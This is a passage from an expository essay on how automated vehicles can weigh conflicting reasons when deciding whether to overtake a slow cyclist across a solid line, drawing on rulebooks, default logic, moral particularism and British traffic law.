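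A rulebook is a finite set of rules with a pre-order, a relation that defines which rules rank at least as high as which others. The relation must be transitive, so if $r_1$ ranks at least as high as $r_2$, and $r_2$ at least as high as $r_3$, then $r_1$ ranks at least as high as $r_3$. It does not have to cover every pair of rules. One rule may rank above another, the two may rank equally, or they may have no ranking relative to each other.

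The ranking of rules then determines a ranking of outcomes. Outcome $x$ is at least as good as outcome $y$, written $x \lesssim y$, under this condition:

$$\text{for every rule } r \text{ with } r(x) > r(y), \text{ there is a higher rule } r' > r \text{ with } r'(x) < r'(y).$$

For $x$ to rank at least as high as $y$, it may do worse on a rule only if it does better on a more important one. Censi and colleagues prove that this relation is transitive too, so a rulebook never ranks three trajectories in a circle. If the rules form a single strict order, the relation is lexicographic, like the order of words in a dictionary. The most important rule on which two trajectories differ then determines their ranking.

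In one of Censi and colleagues' examples, which resembles the cyclist case, a car is going too fast to stop before an obstacle and can only get round it by crossing a double solid line. If the rulebook ranks the collision rule above the line rule, the car crosses. They also prove that some changes to a rulebook, such as ranking two unranked rules or adding a new rule at the very bottom, preserve every strict preference it already contains. A regulator could therefore publish a partial rulebook, and manufacturers could complete it without contradicting it. Censi and colleagues estimate that full coverage of Massachusetts or Singapore would take about 200 rules, including one against scaring farm animals, while NuTonomy's own rulebooks had about 15.

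Recent work has extended and tested rulebooks. Chang, Beyazit and colleagues (2026), in *ScenicRules*, turned 19 driving objectives into rules for evaluating automated driving systems. Their rule for staying on the correct side of the road adds up, over time, the area of the car that is on the wrong side. This corrects a fault in the Delft policymaker's score, which ignores time. Under their rule, a car of 4.5 by 1.8 metres scores about 40 if it spends five seconds fully across the line, and 1,350 if it drifts half a metre over it for ten minutes. Chang and colleagues report that their rules and rankings align well with human judgements in a public dataset of preferences between trajectories. *Real-Time Rulebook-Aware Nonlinear MPC for Autonomous Driving with Priority-Biased Tiered Slacks* (2026) uses rulebooks in a controller that runs while the car is moving.

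### Three rules behind the cyclist

Suppose a rulebook for the cyclist case has three rules: no collision risk, no crossing of the line, and no undue delay. The risk rule counts only risk above an accepted limit of five collisions per million manoeuvres, so that tiny differences in risk do not always decide the choice. The other two rules count seconds over the line and seconds lost. The car has four options. The 600 seconds are the delay over a kilometre in the Delft example, and the other numbers are invented.

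| Trajectory | Risk above the limit (per million) | Time over the line | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay well behind | 0 | 0 s | 600 s |
| Squeeze past within the lane | 15 | 0 s | 10 s |
| Overtake, return promptly | 0 | 5 s | 10 s |
| Overtake, return late | 0 | 12 s | 10 s |

All three rankings below put risk first. They differ only in how they treat the line and the delay.

| Ranking of the rules | What the model returns |
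|---|---|
| Risk, then line, then delay | Stay well behind |
| Risk, then delay, then line | Overtake, return promptly |
| Risk first, line and delay unranked | Both of the above |

Each of the two strict orders selects one trajectory. The partial order rejects two of the four. Squeezing past ranks below every other option because of its risk, and overtaking with a late return ranks below overtaking with a prompt return because it is worse on the line and no better on anything else. The partial order cannot rank the remaining two options against each other, because staying behind is worse on delay, overtaking with a prompt return is worse on the line, and no higher rule separates them.

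Certain changes in the facts make the partial order return a single trajectory. If a lorry approaches, overtaking exceeds the risk limit and the car stays behind. If the double line becomes a broken one, overtaking no longer violates the line rule and the car overtakes. The tracking condition requires this kind of responsiveness, and the model achieves it without weights.

The model would also return both trajectories if the line and the delay had equal rank, because the condition for $x \lesssim y$ lets only a strictly higher rule make up for a violation. But equal rank allows an engineer to merge the two rules into one, for example by adding them with weights. The car would then overtake if a second over the line counted for less than 118 seconds of delay, because overtaking puts it over the line for five seconds and saves 590 seconds of delay.

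Software can also accidentally treat two unranked reasons as equally important. *ScenicRules* calculates an error value by adding up the weights of the rules that a trajectory violates. Each rule has a weight of $2^m$, where $m$ is the number of rules ranked below it. With the line and the delay unranked, both have a weight of 1. If a delay of ten seconds is acceptable, staying behind and overtaking promptly each violate one rule and score 1. The equal scores make the two options look equally bad, although the rulebook contains no such judgement.

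### What a strict order costs

When rules are ranked, any gain on a higher rule, however small, beats every possible gain on a lower one. If not crossing the line ranks above avoiding delay, the car will not cross for even a tenth of a second to save ten minutes, or an hour. If the order is reversed, the car will spend five seconds in the oncoming lane to save one second, even if the cyclist is about to turn off. To imitate the line-first order with a weighted sum, an engineer would have to treat one second over the line as equal to about 6,000 seconds of delay.

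An experiment by Censi and colleagues shows that ranking reasons can have worse consequences than lost time. The planner's input shows two vehicles suddenly appearing about 12 metres ahead, one in each lane, too close for the car to stop in time. When the rulebook treats all collisions alike, the car swerves into the opposite lane, where it has more distance to brake and so hits more slowly. When the rulebook ranks avoiding collisions that are the car's fault above avoiding those that others cause, the car stays in its lane and hits a vehicle coming the wrong way. That impact is faster, but the car is not at fault for it.

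Rules about risk make the difficulty worse, because two trajectories almost never carry exactly the same risk. In a strict order with risk at the top, the lower rules would therefore hardly ever matter. If staying behind the cyclist involved 1.0 collisions per million and overtaking 1.1, the car would stay behind whatever the delay.

Wongpiromsarn (2026), in *Risk-Aware Rulebooks for Multi-Objective Trajectory Evaluation under Uncertainty*, offers a remedy. The original rulebooks compare outcomes that are already known, whereas a planner has to choose before it knows what other people will do. Its choice may also influence them, as when a car slows near a crossing and a pedestrian decides to walk. Wongpiromsarn therefore gives each rule a risk measure $\rho_r$, such as the average violation or the worst case, and a threshold $\gamma_r$. The new rule counts only the excess for a trajectory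 $\tau$:

$$r_{\text{risk}}(\tau) = \max\{\rho_r(\tau) - \gamma_r,\ 0\}.$$

All trajectories below the threshold are equally acceptable under that rule, so the vehicle can use lower-ranked rules to choose among them. The limit of five per million in the cyclist example works this way. Wongpiromsarn also shows that any alternative that beats the chosen trajectory on one rule must do worse on another rule that is not ranked below the first. This gives an inspector a definite reason for each choice.

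The threshold reduces the problem but does not remove it. If delay ranks above the line rule, the vehicle can overtake to save time at a risk of 4.9 collisions per million, but at 5.1 it must stay behind however long the wait. Somebody has to choose the limit, as with the maximum acceptable risk in the Munich planner. Engineers could add a similar allowance to the line rule, say half a second, but they would then have to decide how much crossing is acceptable, which the strict ranking was meant to avoid.

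### When neither option is better

The gap in the partial order could have several explanations. Censi and colleagues present such gaps as freedom for the implementation to settle details that "we do not care about". That describes the exact path round a parked car, but people do care whether the automated vehicle breaks the law. Perhaps nobody has yet worked out which rule matters more. Or there may be no ranking to find, because neither option is better and the two are not equally good.

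Philosophers have argued that this last case is common. Joseph Raz, who called such options incommensurate, gave the example of a choice between a career in law and one as a clarinettist. He thought that if neither career is better, nobody could seriously suggest that they have exactly the same value. Options can lack a common unit without being incommensurate in this sense. People have no unit of justice, but they can still tell that a policy of rejecting immigrants because of their names is less just than one with fair quotas.

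The usual argument for incomparability is the small-improvement argument. Applied to the cyclist, it has four premises:

1. Staying behind is not better than the five-second overtake, and the five-second overtake is not better than staying behind.
2. An overtake that spends 4.5 seconds over the line, and is otherwise the same, is better than the five-second one.
3. The 4.5-second overtake is still not better than staying behind.
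4. If two options are equally good, anything better than one of them is better than the other.

Suppose that staying behind and the five-second overtake were equally good. The second and fourth premises would then imply that the 4.5-second overtake is better than staying behind, which contradicts the third premise. So staying behind and the five-second overtake are not equally good, and by the first premise neither is better than the other.

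A sceptic can reply that the first and third premises are based on confusing ignorance with a fact about value, since one option may be better even if people cannot tell which. Defenders answer that people hesitate in the same way even when they seem to know all they need, as when choosing between coffee and tea. This answer is less convincing for the cyclist, because nobody yet knows whether she would rather have the car pass or stay well behind, and knowing her preference might settle the matter.

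John Broome and others suggest that "better" is vague in these cases, as "bald" is. If so, it is neither true nor false that overtaking is better, and the first and third premises are not true. On this view, people can resolve the matter by choosing a more precise standard (precisification), though the choice among reasonable standards is arbitrary. The fourth premise is harder to reject. If the options are only roughly equal, a small improvement to one can leave them roughly equal, but rough equality is then different from being equally good, so the conclusion stands.

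The philosopher Ruth Chang argues that two options can be comparable even when neither is better and they are not equally good. She calls this fourth relation parity, and it holds between options that differ in quality but are broadly similar in overall value. A dull, secure life and an exciting, precarious one may be on a par. In her view, a person facing such a choice can create a new reason for one option by committing to it.

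A weighted sum cannot represent either view. If a second over the line counts exactly as much as 118 seconds of delay, the two trajectories tie, but shortening the crossing by half a second breaks the tie. The partial rulebook passes the test because it ranks the shorter overtake above the longer one but ranks neither above staying behind. However, it leaves far too many pairs unranked. For example, it cannot compare ten minutes of delay with a tenth of a second over the line, although most people could.

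A range of exchange rates would do better. Suppose reasonable people equate one second over the line with anywhere from 30 to 300 seconds of delay. Overtaking is better at rates below 118 and staying behind is better at rates above that, so the model returns both options. It still returns both if the crossing takes 4.5 seconds. But if overtaking needed only a tenth of a second over the line, it would be better at every rate in the range. If a five-second crossing saved only one minute, staying behind would be better at every rate. The modeller would still have to decide whose views count as reasonable.

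### What this does to human control

*Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control* (Kozlovski, 2025) argues that such cases expose a gap in the theory behind the Delft models. Kozlovski calls a choice underdetermined when the reasons establish neither that one option is better nor that the options are equally good. Tracking requires a system to identify the relevant reasons, weigh them and act on the result, but in an underdetermined choice, weighing them does not give a single result.

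Kozlovski examines three proposals for tracking and finds that none deals with reasons that cannot be compared. Herman Veluwenkamp proposed that systems track only normative reasons, but these can still leave a choice open. Siebert and colleagues proposed explicit moral limits on where and how a system operates, which would exclude some options but leave others unranked. Kozlovski objects that the proximity scale of Mecacci and Santoni de Sio, which might seem to settle every conflict by giving each reason a value, would require inventing a unit of measurement that may not exist. The objection seems too strong, because their procedure uses only the order of the reasons, which needs no unit. But the procedure does need every relevant pair of reasons to be ordered, and the line and the delay may not be.

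It is less clear that tracking itself fails. If reasons permit both staying behind and overtaking promptly, a car that does either has responded to them, provided it rejects the worse options and changes its behaviour when a lorry appears. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's statement of the condition does not require that only one action be right. Kozlovski reads the condition more strictly, because he thinks appropriate responsiveness excludes random or arbitrary decisions.

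Leaving reasons unranked does more harm to tracing. Kozlovski separates three kinds of responsibility: being open to blame for an outcome (accountability), being able to explain and justify it (answerability), and having one's own values expressed in it (attributability). He imagines a meal planner that recommends a banana over a pear because the banana is creamy. The pear is sweet, though, and the system does not rank creaminess above sweetness, so its explanation baffles the user. A car that stayed behind the cyclist "because of the double line" would be no easier to understand if its model did not rank obeying the line above avoiding the delay.

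Kozlovski thinks such an explanation may be enough for assigning blame, since it at least shows that the system did not act on a clearly bad reason. To answer for the choice, a person would need to know how the system chose between two acceptable options. If that step reflects nobody's values, the choice is hard to attribute to anyone. His main examples are systems that advise a doctor or a recruiter, who can still refuse the advice. The passenger in an automated car may not be able to refuse, so the explanation has to come from whoever designed that step.

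### Random choice, defaults and policies

An automated vehicle has to act even if philosophers have not agreed on how it should choose. When two options really are equally good, the standard advice is to pick one at random. Random choice favours no stakeholder, and over many encounters cyclists, drivers and policymakers would each get the outcome they prefer some of the time. It also doesn't present an arbitrary choice as a calculated one. The person who programmed the vehicle to choose at random could still be held accountable for that decision.

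But this advice is for ties, and according to the small-improvement argument, the options are not tied. A lottery would also make the car hard for the cyclist and the drivers behind to predict. The software would have to draw once per encounter and keep to the result. If it tossed a fair coin ten times a second, the car would have a 1 in 1,024 chance of staying behind the cyclist for a full second. If it kept tossing after pulling out, the car might spend two seconds over the line and then drop back for the rest of the kilometre. That would be worse than staying behind throughout, because the car would be delayed just as long and would also have crossed the line.

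A default avoids the dithering. The obvious one here is to stay behind at a comfortable distance, which is lawful and predictable, and the car can still overtake later. While it waits, the car could also ask a human, as Kozlovski suggests, and at 5 km/h there is time. However, the person in the car is an interested party, and a taxi passenger may not want to authorise a traffic offence. A default applied to every such case also always favours the same stakeholder. In the cyclist example, it produces the same behaviour as the strict order that ranks not crossing the line above avoiding delay, but without anyone having argued for that order.

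A road authority could instead decide in advance which reasons take priority. Censi and colleagues want priorities that concern safety and liability to be set by national or global regulation after public debate, rather than by engineers, and would leave the rest to manufacturers. The United Kingdom's 10 mph exception for overtaking cyclists is one such policy. It sets an exact threshold even though the reasons behind it may not determine one, and it gives all road users the same expectations. An authority can also consider the combined effect of thousands of cars crossing the centre line, which can't be judged from a single encounter.

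The advantage of an authority is that people can hold it to account, vote out those who direct it, and demand a different rule. It has no special insight into which option is better, and if the options are incomparable, neither is. Its general policy will also fit some roads badly, and the car would still need a default for cases the authority did not foresee. But if someone asked why the car had waited, the manufacturer could answer that both options were acceptable and the authority had chosen waiting, without claiming that waiting was better.

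## Reasons that change with the situation

In both weighted sums and ranked rules, a consideration always counts on the same side. Delay always favours overtaking, for example, and the double line always counts against it. Other considerations can prevail over either one, but neither ever becomes irrelevant or counts the other way.

Drivers' reasons are less regular. If a driver is dawdling at an empty junction, a car close behind her is a reason to hurry. If she is about to pull out round a cyclist and the car behind has already begun to overtake her, that car is a reason to wait. If the driver behind is a friend following her because he doesn't know the way, his car is a reason to slow down. Any single weight for "vehicle close behind" would be wrong in at least one of these situations.

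### The argument from holism

In *Ethics Without Principles*, the philosopher Jonathan Dancy (2004) holds that reasons in general change with the situation. Under this view, called holism about reasons, a fact that is a reason in one case may be no reason in another, or a reason for the opposite. He also defends particularism, the view that moral judgement does not depend on a supply of principles. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism and Moral Generalism*, W. D. Ross had earlier accepted general principles about prima facie duties, such as the duty to keep promises, which other duties can override. But Ross saw no use in looking for exceptionless principles about what a person ought to do overall. Dancy doubts both kinds of principle.

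Applied to models of driving, the argument runs as follows:

1. A fact that favours a manoeuvre in one situation can be neutral in another, or count against it.
2. A fixed weight or an exceptionless rule gives a fact the same role in every situation.
3. So a model built only from fixed weights and exceptionless rules will misjudge some situations.
4. A modeller can add conditions, but there is no complete list of the facts that can change a reason's role.
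5. So no finite set of principles settles what counts for and against a manoeuvre in every situation.

The first three steps are hard to reject, but they only rule out crude models. A rule can govern how a reason's role changes from case to case, so holism alone does not establish particularism. The argument depends on the claim that the list of conditions is never complete.

Dancy supports this claim by pointing out the many ways a fact can affect a reason without being one itself. The time lost behind the cyclist is a reason to overtake. A red light thirty metres beyond her removes that reason, because the car would gain nothing by passing. An important meeting strengthens the reason to overtake without being a separate reason. Almost any fact about the road might affect a reason in one of these ways. Twenty yes-or-no facts have more than a million combinations, and a reason's role could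 in principle differ in each.

One reply is that the examples use superficial facts. A car behind matters only because of something else, such as its driver's lost time or the risk of a crash, and perhaps these underlying facts always count in the same way. Engineers have good reason to use the underlying facts as variables, but even lost time can change its role. It is hardly a reason to let the driver behind pass if he is fleeing from the police. Similarly, a driver's enjoyment of frightening cyclists is not a reason to tailgate them. The risk of injuring someone is a better candidate for a reason that always counts the same way.

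Particularists have the opposite problem of explaining why some facts matter more reliably than others. Sean McKeever and Michael Ridge object in *Turning on default reasons* (2007) that if anything can be a reason in a suitable context, then pain seems to have the same status as the colour of a shoelace. Some particularists answer that pain is a default reason, which counts unless something undermines it, whereas shoelace colour counts only if something gives it significance. McKeever and Ridge argue that most ways of drawing this distinction are implausible or don't solve the problem.

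Vayrynen (2004), in *Particularism and Default Reasons*, argues that if default reasons depend on what is normal, "normal" cannot mean "in most actual cases". For example, most cyclists on a steep hill might ride so slowly that drivers could lawfully cross the solid line to pass them nearly every time. The line would still be a reason to stay in lane unless something removed that reason. Vayrynen concludes that default reasons do not favour particularism over its rivals, which leaves engineers free to use them.

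### Outweighed, or no longer a reason

A reason can fail to decide the matter in two ways. Another reason may outweigh it, though it still counts, or something may undercut it, so that it no longer counts. The standard example of undercutting is about belief. If an object looks red to someone, she has a reason to believe that it is red. If she then learns that a red lamp is shining on it, its looking red no longer supports her belief, even though she has gained no evidence that it is another colour.

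The same manoeuvre can involve either kind of defeater, depending on the law. Suppose a driver crosses a solid line to avoid a child who has run into the road. If the law has no exception for emergencies, the child's safety outweighs it, but the driver has still broken the law and may have to explain the decision in court. If the law exempts drivers who are avoiding an accident, the driver has not broken it.

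In *Practical Reason and Norms* (1975), Joseph Raz identified a related phenomenon, the exclusionary reason, which is a reason not to act on certain other reasons. A red light, for example, gives a driver a reason to stop and also a reason to disregard the fact that she is in a hurry. On this view, a double solid line likewise gives a driver behind a cyclist a reason to disregard the delay. The weighted sums in the Delft model therefore misrepresent the line even when they favour staying behind, because they count the delay, which the driver should have set aside.

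Raz justifies this by arguing that an authority can be better placed than the driver to judge the reasons that apply to her. A road engineer may know about a dip that hides oncoming motorcycles, while the driver sees only an empty lane. If she decided for herself each time whether to cross the line, she would lose the benefit of what the engineer knows. This argument supports excluding convenience as a reason to cross, but not excluding every reason. Few people think a solid line forbids a driver to swerve round a child, so anyone who models the line this way has to specify which reasons it excludes.

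### Rule 129

British law specifies when drivers may cross a solid centre line. The exceptions are in *General rules, techniques and advice for all drivers and riders*, a section of the Highway Code, the official guide for road users in Great Britain. Rule 129 applies to double white lines where the nearer one is solid. Drivers must not cross or straddle it unless this is safe and they need to enter adjoining premises or a side road. They may also cross it "if necessary, provided the road is clear", to pass a stationary vehicle, or to overtake a cycle, a horse or a road maintenance vehicle travelling at 10 mph (16 km/h) or less. The Highway Code's *Updates* page lists no change to this rule between July 2019 and October 2025.

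The Delft cyclist rides at 5 km/h, so on a British road the Tesla could lawfully have overtaken her once the road was clear. It could not lawfully have done so if she had been riding at around 18 km/h, the speed in the Delft field test.

The legal basis is *The Traffic Signs Regulations and General Directions 2016*, which requires drivers to keep the solid line on their right but lists eight purposes for which they may cross it if crossing is safe and necessary. "Nothing in sub-paragraph (1)(b) is to be taken to prohibit" crossing for these purposes. The regulations therefore treat passing a slow cyclist as an exception to the prohibition rather than as a strong reason that competes with it.

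"Necessary" seems to mean that the car could not pass without crossing the line, rather than that the driver needs to pass. Whether crossing is necessary then depends on how much room a cyclist should have. A car 1.8 m wide, a bicycle 0.6 m wide and a gap of 1.5 m need 3.9 m, which is more than the 3.5 m lane on the Delft road. With a gap of 0.5 m they need only 2.9 m, so crossing would not be necessary. An engineer who chose a small passing distance would therefore also prevent the car from lawfully crossing the line to overtake.

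### The cyclist in default logic

Rules that hold unless something defeats them need a different logic from the one used in mathematics, where a proof stays valid no matter how many facts are added. The philosopher John Pollock writes in *Defeasible Reasoning* that AI researchers rediscovered this kind of reasoning around 1980 without knowing the philosophical literature on it. One result was default logic, which John Horty uses in *Reasons as Defaults* (2007) to build a theory of reasons.

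A default is a rule with a premise and a conclusion, such as "if there is a solid line, don't cross". A model consists of a set of known facts $W$, a set of defaults, and an ordering in which $\delta < \delta'$ means that $\delta'$ has priority over $\delta$. A scenario $S$ is a set of defaults that an agent might rely on together. Relative to a scenario, a default is

- triggered if its premise follows from the facts and the scenario's conclusions,
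- conflicted if the opposite of its conclusion follows from them,
- defeated if a triggered default with higher priority supports the opposite conclusion.

A scenario is stable if it contains exactly the defaults that are triggered and neither conflicted nor defeated:

$$S = \{\delta : \delta \in \text{Triggered}(S),\ \delta \notin \text{Conflicted}(S),\ \delta \notin \text{Defeated}(S)\}.$$

A further condition excludes scenarios whose defaults only support one another in a circle. In Horty's theory, a fact is a reason when it is the premise of a triggered default.

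The cyclist case needs three defaults to begin with:

| Default | If | Then |
|---|---|---|
| $\delta_{\text{line}}$ | There is a solid line on the car's side | Don't cross |
| $\delta_{\text{delay}}$ | The cyclist is delaying the car | Cross and overtake |
| $\delta_{129}$ | She is riding at 10 mph or less, the road is clear, and the car can't pass without crossing | Exclude $\delta_{\text{line}}$ |

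Let the line have priority over the delay, so $\delta_{\text{delay}} < \delta_{\text{line}}$, and suppose that the cyclist is riding at 12 mph. Both the line and the delay trigger their defaults, but the exception is not triggered. The scenario containing only $\delta_{\text{line}}$ is stable, because the line defeats the delay and nothing defeats the line. The scenario containing only $\delta_{\text{delay}}$ is not stable, because the line defeats its only member. The car stays behind. (Without the priority both scenarios would be stable, and the logic would leave the choice open in the same way as a rulebook with two unranked rules.)

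Now suppose she slows to 8 mph and the road is clear. Horty handles exclusion by adding a condition to the definition of triggering, so that a default is triggered only if its premise holds and the scenario does not exclude it. The exception excludes $\delta_{\text{line}}$, so $\delta_{\text{line}}$ can't defeat anything. The only stable scenario is $\{\delta_{\text{delay}}, \delta_{129}\}$, and the car overtakes. The line still has priority over the delay, but it is no longer a reason in this situation.

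The exception is not itself a reason to overtake. If the car is about to turn off, the delay default is not triggered, so the model contains no reason to cross. If the cyclist signals a right turn, a fourth default, which opposes overtaking and takes priority over the delay default, keeps the car behind her even though passing would be legal.

Horty's answer to Dancy is that reasons can depend on context without making principles useless. Here, the line is a reason at 12 mph but not at 8 mph, as holism allows, yet the same three general rules produce both results.

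Horty uses the same mechanism for undercutting and for Raz's exclusionary reasons, but it fits undercutting better. For Raz, the driver's hurry is still a reason at the red light, although she should not act on it. In Horty's logic, an excluded default provides no reason. The vehicle may perform the same manoeuvre either way, but if it explained itself, it would have to say either that the passenger's delay didn't matter (Horty) or that it wasn't entitled to consider the delay (Raz).

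Another limitation, which matters more in the cyclist example, is that the basic definition does not let weaker defaults combine to defeat a stronger one. If the reason not to cross the line has priority over each of the passenger's delay, the drivers queuing behind and the cyclist's discomfort, it also has priority over all three together. An engineer can add a default that applies when all three hold and give it a higher priority. But six reasons for overtaking have 57 combinations of two or more, and somebody would have to decide which of them defeat the reason not to cross the line.

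### Could a weight do the same job?

An engineer might reply that the exception just sets the line's weight to zero. Suppose the line counts 8 against crossing, the cyclist's dislike of close overtaking counts 4 against, and the delay counts 10 in favour. The reasons against crossing outweigh the delay by 12 to 10. If the exception sets the line's weight to 0, the delay outweighs the cyclist's dislike by 10 to 4, and the car crosses. Exclusion would produce the same manoeuvre, so no one can tell from the car's behaviour alone which model it uses.

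But the line's weight has to be exactly zero whenever the conditions of rule 129 hold, whatever it was before, because a reduced weight can still change the decision. If the engineer halves it to 4 and the delay counts only 6, the reasons for staying behind outweigh the delay by 8 to 6, and the car stays behind because of a line that does not legally apply. On a dangerous road where the line counts 80, even a tenth of its weight would have the same effect. The formula therefore needs a switch that contains those conditions, which amounts to a rule about when the line is a reason. With this switch, the engineer keeps the weighted sum but adds the structure that default logic makes explicit.

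The exception removes only the legal reason. The danger of meeting an oncoming car remains, and because this danger changes gradually, weights or a risk estimate may suit it better. For example, a car overtakes at 30 km/h, starting 8 m behind the cyclist and returning to its lane 8 m ahead of her, while oncoming traffic also travels at 30 km/h. The driver needs a clear view of about 54 m if the cyclist rides at 5 km/h and about 96 m if she rides at 16 km/h. At 17 km/h, the driver needs only slightly more, but the legal prohibition applies again in full.

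### Where the list of exceptions ends

The British list is limited to eight purposes, but the government can add to it. In July 2020 it added electric scooters used in official trials, in England only. Some of the list's terms are also open to interpretation. One purpose is "circumstances outside the control of the driver", which could cover a great deal, and the regulations do not define "safe" or "necessary".

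The list also omits cases that seem to deserve the same treatment. A mobility scooter travelling at 8 mph is as slow and vulnerable as a bicycle, but is neither a pedal cycle nor a horse. A particularist would expect such gaps. A defender of rules can answer that a driver should stay behind the mobility scooter until the government changes the law, because a predictable rule is worth some bad results. This is a reasonable defence of the law, but anyone who makes it accepts that the list leaves out some of the reasons that bear on overtaking.

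Several groups write the exceptions that a vehicle uses, and mistakes can arise as the work passes between them. Ministers make the regulations, courts interpret them, and engineers decide how many metres of visible road count as "clear". The regulations permit crossing the line to avoid an accident, but rule 129 of the Highway Code does not mention this, so a programmer who worked only from the Code would leave the exception out. Rule 165 also forbids overtaking across the solid line and cites rule 129 in brackets. In default logic these are two defaults, and the exception has to exclude both. If the programmer overlooked the brackets, the car would never overtake across the line, even where rule 129 allows it.

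The vehicle also has to perceive the conditions. A camera can detect some of them, such as the sign that a road maintenance vehicle must display on its rear, but a scooter in an official trial may look much like a privately owned one. Speed measurements are imperfect. If the cyclist is riding at 15 km/h and the car's readings have a standard error of 1 km/h, about one reading in seven will put her above the limit. The car may also affect the cyclist's speed. Cyclists in the Delft field test sped up because of the car behind them, and a cyclist riding at 15 km/h who did the same could exceed the limit, so that the car would no longer be permitted to pass her.

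When the car is unsure, its behavior depends on its default assumption. If it assumes the prohibition applies until it has confirmed every condition for an exception, it will sometimes wait needlessly behind a slow cyclist. If it assumes the road is clear until it detects an oncoming vehicle, it will be allowed to cross when a sensor fails. The second error is much worse, so the exception should require positive evidence that the road is clear.

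### Putting the law into logic

Researchers were formalising traffic rules by hand well before 2025. Many of them use temporal logic, which adds operators such as "always" and "until" to ordinary logic. With $\mathbf{G}$ for "at all times", the cyclist exception might read

$$\mathbf{G}\,\big(\text{over the line} \rightarrow (\text{slow cyclist} \wedge \text{road clear} \wedge \text{crossing needed})\big).$$

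If the cyclist speeds up to 17 km/h while the car is beside her, the car immediately violates this formula, although it pulled out lawfully. A better formula would refer to her speed when the overtake began. The British regulations do not specify which moment counts, so whoever writes the formula has to choose. Adding another exception also requires rewriting the formula, whereas in default logic it requires adding a default.

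Deontic logic deals with obligation and permission. *Integrating Legal and Logical Specifications in Perception, Prediction, and Planning* reports that early work using it treated traffic laws as obligations that a driver could sometimes violate with justification. This fits cases where one reason outweighs another, but not the case of a driver who relies on rule 129, because she violates nothing. Defeasible logics, which include default logic, can represent this difference. The reference list of *Knowledge Integration Strategies in Autonomous Vehicle Prediction and Planning* (2025) includes a "temporal deontic defeasible logic" for vehicle regulations, which combines all three approaches.

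*SanDRA* (2025) lets a language model propose driving actions and checks them against German traffic rules written in temporal logic. It keeps the rules out of the model's instructions because the model might interpret them ambiguously. Its example is the rule that the distance to the vehicle ahead must "generally" be large enough to stop safely. A formula has no equivalent of "generally", so whoever writes it must list the exceptions or leave them out. *Cross-Border Legal Adaptation of Autonomous Vehicle Design* (2025) applies defeasible reasoning to the differences between British and American rules, and ranks rules in four priority levels by how mandatory they are. It lists turning at a red light as prohibited in Britain and allowed in the United States, but the American permission has exceptions, such as when a sign forbids the turn.

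*Structured Four-Stage Legal Translation* (Zin, Fungwacharakorn and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a language model, GPT-4.1, could translate legal rules into Prolog, a programming language based on logic. The test used twenty rules that German courts had derived from a single road marking, the solid white line. One method gave the model each rule in ordinary English with 19 worked examples, and another did the same with a more regular, logic-like English. The researchers' own method used no examples and told the model to identify who may or may not do what and under which exceptions, then describe the scene, and then write the code.

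| Input and method | Correct translations out of 20 |
|---|---|
| Four stages, ordinary English | 15 |
| Worked examples, ordinary English | 12 |
| Worked examples, logic-like English | 11 |

The four-stage method got four rules right that ordinary English and examples had got wrong, but it also got one wrong that they had got right. With so few rules, that difference could easily be chance. GPT-4.1 is also an old model by now, and newer ones may do better. But even the best method got a quarter of the rules wrong, and an error in a prohibition is serious.

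The failures are relevant to the cyclist case. All three methods got one of the twenty rules wrong that forbids a driver to start overtaking if the lane is too narrow to do it without crossing the line, because they did not connect the narrow lane to the prohibition. Zin and colleagues report that the model often captured exceptions introduced by "unless", but did not consistently determine which of two conflicting rules took precedence. The model also wrote conditions such as "safe distance" without giving a distance, and turned "stop until the light turns green" into a permanent prohibition because their version of Prolog could not express time. They suggest adding a layer of defeasible reasoning to resolve conflicts, which would supply the priorities and exclusions that Horty's logic uses.

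Researchers can also test whether driving software obeys a formalised law. *MakSafe* (2026) describes an earlier tool, LawBreaker, that combines formal traffic rules with fuzz testing, running the software on many automatically varied scenes to provoke failures. Such a test can show that the software breaks the formula, but not that the formula has left out an exception.

### Does competent judgement imply a pattern?

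Frank Jackson, Philip Pettit and Michael Smith argued in *Ethical Particularism and Patterns* (2000) that there must be a pattern for the rules to capture, one that connects the ordinary facts of a case to the verdict. Particularists deny this. People learn words such as "right" from a limited number of examples, then apply them to new cases in ways that others can understand and largely predict. If right actions had nothing in common at the level of ordinary facts, the examples would give a learner no basis for judging new ones. The pattern may still be too complicated for anyone to state.

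The argument seems to apply to driving. Learners see perhaps a few dozen overtakes, and most can then judge a road they have never driven on. Unless they are guessing, they have learned something that the roads have in common.

Dancy answers that a competent person has learned what kinds of difference a fact can make, not a rule that determines which one it makes in each case. An experienced driver knows that a car behind her may be a reason to hurry, to wait or to slow down, and she can tell which when she sees the scene. Other particularists add that the cases may resemble one another only to someone who already understands what matters in them. A cyclist's glance over her shoulder, a ball rolling into the road and a bus with its doors open have little in common physically, but a driver sees all three as warnings.

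Jackson, Pettit and Smith can reply that if a driver's brain reliably sorts such scenes, it responds to some physical pattern, however disorderly. This seems right, but engineers need a rule that an inspector can read, and a pattern that only a trained brain or neural network can detect does not provide one.

A small experiment in *Differentiable Modal Logic for Multi-Agent Diagnosis, Orchestration and Communication* (2026) combines learning from observations with one rule written by an expert. The model is trained on observations of law-abiding drivers at a pedestrian crossing with a traffic light. These drivers enter only when the light is green, no pedestrian is within three metres and no emergency vehicle is present, and they never stop on the crossing. The model must infer which moves the hidden norm permits in 384 possible situations, about 81 of which never occur in the observations.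 The expert's rule extends what the model has learned to those situations. The researchers also require that every situation permit at least one move, because otherwise everything would count as obligatory.

The experiment illustrates why examples alone may not be enough. Exceptions to traffic rules mostly concern rare situations, and watching drivers stop at red lights cannot show what they would do in a situation that never arose. The experiment does not settle the philosophical dispute, because the researchers wrote the hidden norm themselves, so a pattern was certain to exist.

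The dispute about whether a pattern exists matters less for automated vehicles than for ethics, because a vehicle's software already links every possible sensor reading to some manoeuvre. That link is a pattern, even if morality has none. A particularist can accept this and still doubt that anyone could write down the right pattern in advance.

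## Inferring reasons from how people drive

The models described so far all start with reasons that someone has stated, such as an expert in an interview or a ministry in its regulations. Researchers can instead record how people drive and infer the preferences that would make them drive that way. If this succeeds, it reveals the drivers' motivating reasons, which may differ from the reasons that would justify their driving.

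The approach is attractive because people are bad at stating trade-offs. Few drivers could say how many seconds of delay they would accept to avoid spending one second over the line, but they make that trade-off each time they decide whether to overtake.

### Inverse reinforcement learning

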